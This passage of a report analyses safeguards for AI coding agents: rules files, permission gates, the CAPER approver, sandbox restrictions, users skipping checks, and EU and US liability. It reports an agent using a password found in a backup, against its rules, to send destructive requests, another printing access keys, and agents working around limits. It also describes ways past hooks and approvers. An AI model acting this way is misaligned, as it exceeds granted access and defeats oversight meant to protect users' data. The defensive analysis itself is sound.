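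With the gate in place, the agents tried to make a forbidden request in only five of 90 runs, three without the rules file and two with it. The gate stopped all five. With the neutral file and no gate, requests of the same kind reached the service in seven of 45 runs, and the service refused three of them.

All five attempts came from OpenCode, a coding tool running a DeepSeek model. In one, the rules file prohibited the agent from using any password it hadn't been given for the task. The agent took an administrator's password from a backup file anyway and sent seven requests to the destructive route. In its final message, the agent mentioned that the rules required a second person's confirmation.

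Rules files may still have some effect. Without the file, OpenCode tried to use a password it had found in all five runs, but with the file it tried only once. Because of a mistake in Dhuri's script, the gate was in place for every run with the rules file and every run with no file, so nobody knows how often those agents would have succeeded without the gate. The gate's perfect record is also less impressive than it sounds, because Dhuri knew every forbidden request in advance, which a real team usually doesn't.

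The rules file also did some harm. One rule required a unique key on any request that might be repeated, so that a payment couldn't go through twice. Another required the agent to follow the task exactly. Codex applied the first rule to parts of the program not mentioned in the task, and its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Dhuri accepts that Codex's reading of the rules was defensible, and the hidden tests reflect Dhuri's own reading. Even so, a control's effect shouldn't depend on which agent reads it, as it did here.

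### Judging a command by what it does

A hook can test a command as well as read its text. *Shall We Approve?*, published in October 2026, introduces CAPER, a system that tries out each command before deciding whether to allow it. In the paper's example, a command deletes temporary build files and then rebuilds the program in one project, but the identical command deletes the source code in another because of that project's build instructions. An approver that sees only the command can't tell which will happen.

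CAPER handles each shell command in four steps:

1. It saves a snapshot of the container in which the agent is working.
2. It runs the command there with the network off, records what the command does, and holds back the output.
3. It gives a separate AI approver the user's request, the conversation, the command and a short report of the effects, such as changed files, attempted connections and any reading of passwords.
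4. If the approver allows the command, CAPER keeps the result and releases the output. If not, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

The researchers tested CAPER on two sets of tasks. Another team created the first, SABER, which has 682 suitable tasks in which carelessly carrying out an ordinary request causes harm. The researchers built the second, YoloFS-Ext, by extending an earlier benchmark. In each of its 102 tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task also has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

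| Check on the agent | Harmful outcomes, SABER | Harmful outcomes, YoloFS-Ext | Dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks completed safely | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | 17.6% | n/a |
| Auto mode in Claude Code | 14.8% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| CAPER as a hook in Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% |
| CAPER in the researchers' own tool | 6.7% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

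The middle two rows are the fairest comparison because the researchers kept the same agent and approver models and replaced only the built-in classifier. The improvement on YoloFS-Ext is far too large to be due to chance. On SABER, the 95% intervals overlap slightly (12.2% to 18.0% for auto mode, 7.8% to 12.7% for the hook), but the difference is probably real.

CAPER did better because its approver had a report of the effects, not because it was stricter. Without that report, the same approver let harm through in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. With it, those figures fell to 7.8% and 1.0%. Auto mode blocked the harmful command in four of the 102 dangerous tasks and the harmless one in four of the 102 twins, as one would expect from a classifier that can't tell the two apart.

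The researchers built YoloFS-Ext around the weakness that CAPER addresses, so the fall from 62.7% to 6.9% shows only that the method solves the problem it was designed for. The fall from 14.8% to 10.0% on SABER is a better guide to the benefit in everyday work, although the researchers also corrected that benchmark's scoring. Under the original scoring, the hook cut harmful outcomes from 16.0% to 12.2%.

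The agent and the classifier both ran on another company's model, so neither result measures auto mode as Anthropic sells it. Anthropic's own models might have attempted fewer harmful actions or caught more of them.

Compared with auto mode, the hook reduced harmful outcomes from 18.5% to 2.2% in SABER's tasks about leaking information, but they rose from 13.0% to 18.2% in its tasks about destroying data. The increase amounts to only about four tasks and may well be chance, but a developer worried mainly about a database shouldn't assume that CAPER would help.

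CAPER can protect a database stored in the container. In one test, the user asked the agent to run a routine database update, but the project's update command also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed the command. CAPER's report showed the database file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the approver blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the legitimate part of the update.

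The online shop's live database is probably on another server, and CAPER can't undo anything that happens there. It runs commands with the network off, so the approver would see a failed connection and have to guess what the command would have done. CAPER also checks only shell commands. The researchers didn't test it against an attacker who knows about it and could write a program that does nothing harmful during the trial run and causes damage later.

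The running cost is modest, at about 1.9 cents in model fees per SABER task. The snapshots added about half a second to an allowed command and a second and a half to a blocked one, and the approver usually took about three seconds.

### What restrictions cost

Strict boundaries also make agents perform worse. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 combinations of model and coding tool on 89 programming tasks under three levels of restriction. The loosest gave the agent full control of its machine. The middle level removed administrator rights. The strictest also limited network access to a fixed list of 205 domains and stopped the agent from changing files outside a small workspace.

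At the strictest level, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points across all combinations, and the cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but the largest rise in cost. Seven of the 89 tasks became impossible because they required something the rules forbade. On the other 82, success fell by 2.4 to 13.5 points.

Most of the drop in success came from removing administrator rights. Across the 82 solvable tasks, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 66.9% at the middle level, which removed those rights, and to 65.1% at the strictest, which also limited network and file access. These added limits do the most to protect data and lowered success fairly little, though they raised spending further.

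Most of the added failures (83.5%) came from the 32 tasks for which the researchers had to devise a new solution that obeyed the strictest rules. On the other 50 tasks, the standard solution still worked under those rules, and success barely changed. A company could run its own routine jobs under the new limits to find out which ones break before it gives agents the work.

Agents rarely gave up when something blocked them. Those that ran into the network limit hit it about ten times per attempt on average. In two tasks the researchers examined closely, nearly all the extra cost came from agents building workarounds, such as compiling a program from source because they couldn't download it. That persistence helps agents finish their work, but it is also a reason to distrust any rule that an agent can get around by rewording a command.

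Davidovich and colleagues measured how much the restrictions hindered the agents, but not how much harm they prevented. They also didn't tell the agents about the limits in advance. The restrictions might hinder agents less if a team listed the permitted download sites in its rules file.

### Users who weaken their own protection

The main objection to relying on users is that many of them switch off their protection. According to Anthropic's figures, 62% of Claude Code users have skipped permission checks in bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode.

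Some OpenAI staff have similar habits. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of Codex users at the company allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself with protections switched off. If people at an AI company do this, better training for ordinary users probably won't solve the problem.

These figures don't measure carelessness precisely. The 62% includes both people who always skip every check and people who once told Claude Code to stop asking about a harmless test command. Some bypass sessions may be well protected, because Anthropic advises people to use that mode only inside a container or similar isolation, but it hasn't published how many people follow this advice. Both companies also used these figures to argue for their own automated approvers.

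A safeguard that relies on constant attention is weak. Anthropic tells users they are responsible for reviewing proposed commands before approving them, but its own paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands.

### Setting the controls once

The best answer to this objection is for an administrator to set the controls once, in a place where users can't loosen them when they're busy. Claude Code supports part of this through managed settings, which override almost everything a user chooses. An administrator can use them to forbid bypass mode, make Claude Code ignore users' own permission rules and hooks, and prevent it from starting without its sandbox.

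Controls outside the tool are stronger still. A company firewall and a read-only database account work the same way whether the employee uses Claude Code, Codex or no agent. But an agent usually inherits its user's access, so these controls work only if the company also limits what employees can reach from the machines where they run agents.

Administrators make mistakes too, as Dhuri's experiment shows. Dhuri noted three times that the faulty script matched the plan, and found the error about three weeks after writing it. The setup also left access keys for four AI companies where every agent could read them, and one agent printed all four keys.

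Davidovich and colleagues guarded against such errors by testing the boundary before every run. Their software tried forbidden actions to confirm that they failed, and permitted ones to confirm that they worked. If a check failed, the run didn't start. An ordinary company could do the same by trying to reach its live database from inside the agent's container each morning.

### How far hooks and settings depend on the vendor

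A hook runs the user's own program, but Claude Code controls when the program runs and whether its result takes effect. When Anthropic adds a tool or changes a default, the same hook may cover less than it did before. For example, Claude Code's Monitor tool can start shell commands, but hooks written for shell commands did not check the ones started this way until version 2.1.314.

When a hook fails, the action it was meant to check can still go ahead. If a hook sends each action to a checking service and that service goes down, Claude Code lets the action continue by default, though since version 2.1.295 users can choose to block it instead. Anthropic's 2025 documentation described a similar default for scripts. One error code blocked the action and any other error let it run, so a crash in the user's script could turn the control off.

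Add-ons called mods can approve actions that a deny rule or a hook has blocked when a person uses Claude Code without managed settings or a company login. The user has to install the mod first, and in companies the block holds by default. But an individual who wrote a deny rule and later installed a mod could easily not know that the mod can override the rule.

Anthropic's own advice reflects these limits. The company recommends permission rules over a hook's built-in filter for a firm ban, and the sandbox over permission rules for limits that don't depend on a command's wording. It also warns that even a sandbox leaves some risk. Vendors' mistakes can also make controls fail, as happened when deny rules didn't work on long commands. Users can catch some of these problems by trying a harmless forbidden action after every update.

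The sandbox depends less on Anthropic because the operating system enforces it and outsiders can inspect the setup software, which Anthropic has published. Anthropic still decides which of the agent's tools run inside the sandbox, but users who set up their own container or virtual machine make that decision themselves.

### Who can afford the work

A company with security staff can do most of this. Garner Health, for example, used managed settings to give all its employees the same configuration. But that configuration made auto mode the default, so the company still relies on Anthropic's classifier.

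A freelancer has to do the same work alone. Claude Code's sandbox works on a Mac without extra software, but Linux users have to install some, and recent versions of Ubuntu also require a change to the system's security settings. Someone then has to update the list of permitted addresses as projects change. The agent may also cost more to run. If the cost increases that Davidovich and colleagues measured applied to everyday work, a team spending $1,000 a month on an agent would spend about $1,160 to $2,670 under the strictest rules.

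A freelancer can still get much of the protection through simple steps, such as giving the agent a read-only password and storing backups under a separate account. These two steps would prevent or repair many of the worst accidents, and neither depends on the vendor.

People who can't program are in the weakest position. A beginner building an application with an agent may not know that a database can have more than one account. For these users, the vendor has to supply limits on what the agent can reach along with the agent. Anthropic does some of this when it runs Claude Code on its own servers. Each session gets an isolated virtual machine with limited network access, the user's real GitHub password stays outside it, and the agent can push changes only to the branch it is working on.

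The vendor still designs that protection and sets its defaults, so its conflict of interest continues to affect the users least able to protect themselves. But outsiders can test a fixed boundary more easily than a classifier's judgement, because a connection to a forbidden address either opens or fails.

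## Do liability law and insurance change what the company stands to lose?

Liability law usually changes very little about what an AI company stands to lose when its product harms a business customer. If a coding agent destroys a customer's data, the AI company's standard contract leaves most or all of the loss with the customer. A European directive due to apply from 9 December 2026 overrides such contracts when private individuals claim, but it excludes data used even partly for work, which is most of the data coding agents handle. Insurers could reward stronger controls, but they have little data on losses.

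### What the contracts make vendors pay

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* offer its services to businesses "as is", with no promise that they are free of errors. Anthropic excludes liability for indirect losses, including lost profits, revenue and data. It limits its liability for anything else to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, even if Anthropic was negligent. It covers customers against outsiders' lawsuits only when these concern intellectual property. If an agent leaked a hospital's records and the patients sued the hospital, Anthropic wouldn't have to cover the hospital's costs. Individuals who use Claude Code through a Free, Pro or Max plan have separate terms.

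The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement has a similar 12-month cap but lifts it for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. OpenAI also promises that its services will broadly match their documentation. That promise may not help a customer if Auto-review fails to protect their database, because OpenAI tells users not to treat the feature as a security guarantee. OpenAI accepts no liability for beta features.

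Suppose a company pays Anthropic $2,000 a month. Auto mode wrongly approves a command, and the agent deletes the company's live database.

| Loss | Amount | Recoverable under Anthropic's terms? |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the data | $30,000 | Arguable, since the terms list lost data as an indirect loss |
| Refunds to the company's own customers | $20,000 | Probably not |
| Lost profit | $150,000 | No |

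The cap is $24,000, so the customer can recover at most 12% of its $200,000 loss. It would first have to show that Anthropic broke the contract or was negligent. If it has a one-in-five chance of winning the full $24,000, Anthropic's expected payment is $4,800, which adds 0.024 to *s*, the vendor's share of the harm. Because of the cap, Anthropic would pay no more in damages for a $20 million loss than for this one.

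The cap rises with spending, so a customer that pays $10 million a year has a cap of $10 million. For that customer, the exclusion of lost profits probably matters more than the cap. Large customers may also be able to negotiate better terms.

### Who can claim under the new European rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they weren't careless. It treats software as a product, including software that runs on the vendor's servers, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. Vendors can't exclude or cap this liability by contract.

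Only people can claim, not companies, and only for certain losses:

| What the agent damages | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A private person's family photos, with no backup | Yes, including the cost of recovering them |
| The same photos, with a free backup | Usually not, because there is no financial loss |
| A freelancer's client files | No |
| Files used both privately and for work | No |
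| A laptop used both privately and for work | Yes |
| A company's live database | No |

The Directive covers property used for both private and professional purposes, such as a laptop, but not data used for both. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) leaves out the exception for data when it tells sole traders that mixed use is covered.

The Directive doesn't cover a company's lost data, lost revenue or repair costs, so PocketOS couldn't have used it to recover anything. It doesn't cover data leaks either, though European privacy law may provide compensation for them.

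### How a claim over an approver might go

A private person with a covered loss would have several advantages. For example, courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. An automated approver fits the description of a product meant to prevent damage well, although a vendor could reply that the product is the whole coding agent, whose purpose is to write code.

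A warning can't make a defective product safe, so a vendor couldn't escape liability just by describing its classifier as "best-effort". Courts must also consider foreseeable misuse. The Directive's example is a machine operator who loses concentration, much like a user with approval fatigue. A court could still reduce the compensation if the user was at fault, for instance by negligently failing to install an update, but not on the grounds that a hacker had exploited the defect. That rule would help victims of prompt injection.

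The rules on evidence may matter most. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, which could include unpublished miss rates. If the vendor refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the vendor proves otherwise. Germany will go further by letting its courts order disclosure from companies that aren't being sued, such as software suppliers, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).

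If a faulty update led agents to delete thousands of people's private files, each person's claim might be too small to justify a lawsuit. But those people could bring a collective claim, which every EU country must now allow in consumer cases.

### Dates and national laws

As of early December, the EU hasn't delayed the Directive. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes one correction, which confirmed that the Directive covers products placed on the market on 9 December itself.

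Each country must write the Directive into its own law. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer, and Germany published its act on 27 October. Reed Smith counted 11 other countries with draft laws at that point, and found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Anthropic's European business customers sign contracts with a company based in Ireland. Ireland had published no draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Its government says it will meet the deadline. In countries that miss the deadline, people generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a company.

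National laws will also differ. Most countries let a manufacturer escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. Finland's draft law doesn't include this defence, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025).

Claude Code and Codex were on sale before 9 December, so it isn't clear when the Directive will apply to them. Ordinary updates don't make a product new, but a "substantial modification" can. Courts may have to decide whether a particular release changed the product and its risks enough to qualify. Until a court does, a vendor can argue that the 1985 rules still apply, and those don't clearly cover software or compensate people for lost data.

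### Secure defaults and 24-hour reports

A second law, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024), also protects business users. It sets security requirements for software and connected devices but doesn't provide compensation for losses. It probably covers Claude Code and Codex when people install them on their own computers. Checks that run on the vendor's servers count as part of the product if the product can't perform one of its functions without them.

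From 11 December 2027, products must come with a "secure by default configuration" and without known exploitable vulnerabilities, according to Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025). A manufacturer and a business customer can agree on different defaults only for a tailor-made product. Regulators haven't settled whether auto mode would count as a secure default. An approver that hidden instructions can fool looks like a security problem, while one that misunderstands a request like "clean up old branches" may only be unreliable.

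The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability, or that a severe incident has affected a product's security. A full notification is due within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). A final report is due within 14 days of a fix for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident. A researcher's demonstration, such as Johann Rehberger's attack on auto mode, probably wouldn't trigger these duties unless criminals started using it.

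The EU is also negotiating a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the package would create an entry point in each country for incident reports under several laws. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from June, doesn't list the Cyber Resilience Act among the laws it would amend.

This Act could cost a vendor far more than a customer's contract claim. Once it applies in full, the maximum fine for breaking its main requirements will be €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion, and 2.5% of that would be $825 million. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, but no contract with a customer can limit the fine.

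### The United States

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that someone else was partly at fault. The companies in a case like PocketOS's could therefore still blame one another.

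AB 316 doesn't create a new right to compensation or remove contractual caps on damages. California law, which governs Anthropic's commercial contracts outside Europe, does restrict those caps. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's Supreme Court held that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury. An approver's ordinary mistakes wouldn't count as wilful. American courts also often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses when the claim isn't based on a contract, and they haven't settled when software counts as a product.

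No American court appears to have decided who pays when a coding agent destroys data, perhaps partly because both vendors' business terms send disputes to private arbitration. An arbitrator's decision sets no precedent and may never become public, in which case other customers can't learn from it.

### What an insurer could do

An insurer loses money if it underestimates a product's risk, so it has a reason to find out the real miss rate. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of losing $1 million to an agent's mistake. Its expected loss is $10,000 a year, and an insurer would charge somewhat more than that. If a better approver halved the risk, the fair premium would fall by $5,000. Customers who can't observe a miss rate could then compare premiums, and vendors would have a commercial reason to reduce misses.

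Insurers can also refuse to pay unless the customer keeps certain controls on. Vendors already set similar conditions. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, business customers can lose their protection against intellectual property claims over the agent's output if they disable relevant safety features.

The AI Underwriting Company, which arranges insurance for AI agents, created the AIUC-1 standard to give insurers a way to measure agents' security, safety and reliability. Its requirements include restricting unsafe actions and having an outside party test those restrictions. The accounting and security firm Schellman was the first auditor accredited to certify companies against the standard. The AI Underwriting Company has its own conflict of interest, because it profits if more companies want certificates and insurance. An insurer that pays claims with its own money has a stronger reason to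 insist on strict tests.

### Why insurance may not work

Insurers have few past losses from which to estimate the risk. If an insurer had covered 300 companies for a year without a claim, the true annual risk could still be as high as about 1%. By the time the insurer had better data, the vendor would have changed the classifier many times.

Many customers could also suffer losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies that each have a 1% annual chance of losing $100,000. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, and the total will rarely be far from $10 million. If the losses all come from one faulty update, the insurer might pay nothing for decades and then owe $1 billion in a day. The average annual cost is the same, but far fewer insurers could survive a $1 billion payout.

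Insurance may not be available for the most extreme incidents. Anthropic warned investors that the damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. Such an incident would be far worse than a deleted database. Liability also has a limit, because a company can't pay more than it owns, however much a court awards.

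Insurance doesn't necessarily make the vendor bear more of the harm either. If the customer buys the policy, the insurer pays the customer and may then try to recover the money from the vendor. In a contract claim, the insurer would usually face the same liability cap as the customer.

### Does liability make vendors publish less?

A vendor that publishes its miss rate gives claimants evidence to use against it. Anthropic's 17% figure, for example, would help someone argue that the company knew auto mode let dangerous actions through. The law firm Reed Smith is already advising clients to protect confidential legal analysis and commercially sensitive information before the Directive's disclosure rules take effect.

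Keeping results secret will be less useful under the Directive, because courts can order vendors to disclose them. A vendor also can't defend itself by saying it didn't know about a defect, since the test is whether anyone could have discovered it with the most advanced knowledge available.

The greater danger is that vendors will measure less. A court can order a vendor to disclose or organise existing evidence, but that doesn't help if the vendor never ran the test. Requiring vendors to measure miss rates would address this better than liability alone. There is no sign yet that vendors are publishing less, but few customers can currently use the figures to win large damages.

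The objection that vendors will shift the risk to users is stronger, because they already do so. OpenAI's service terms of 13 November 2026 make users responsible for what its "agentic features" do and for supervising them appropriately. The terms don't specify whether those features include Codex. In Europe, such a clause can't remove a private person's rights under the Directive. Businesses have no equivalent protection there, so a vendor facing more claims could rewrite its contracts instead of changing its approver.
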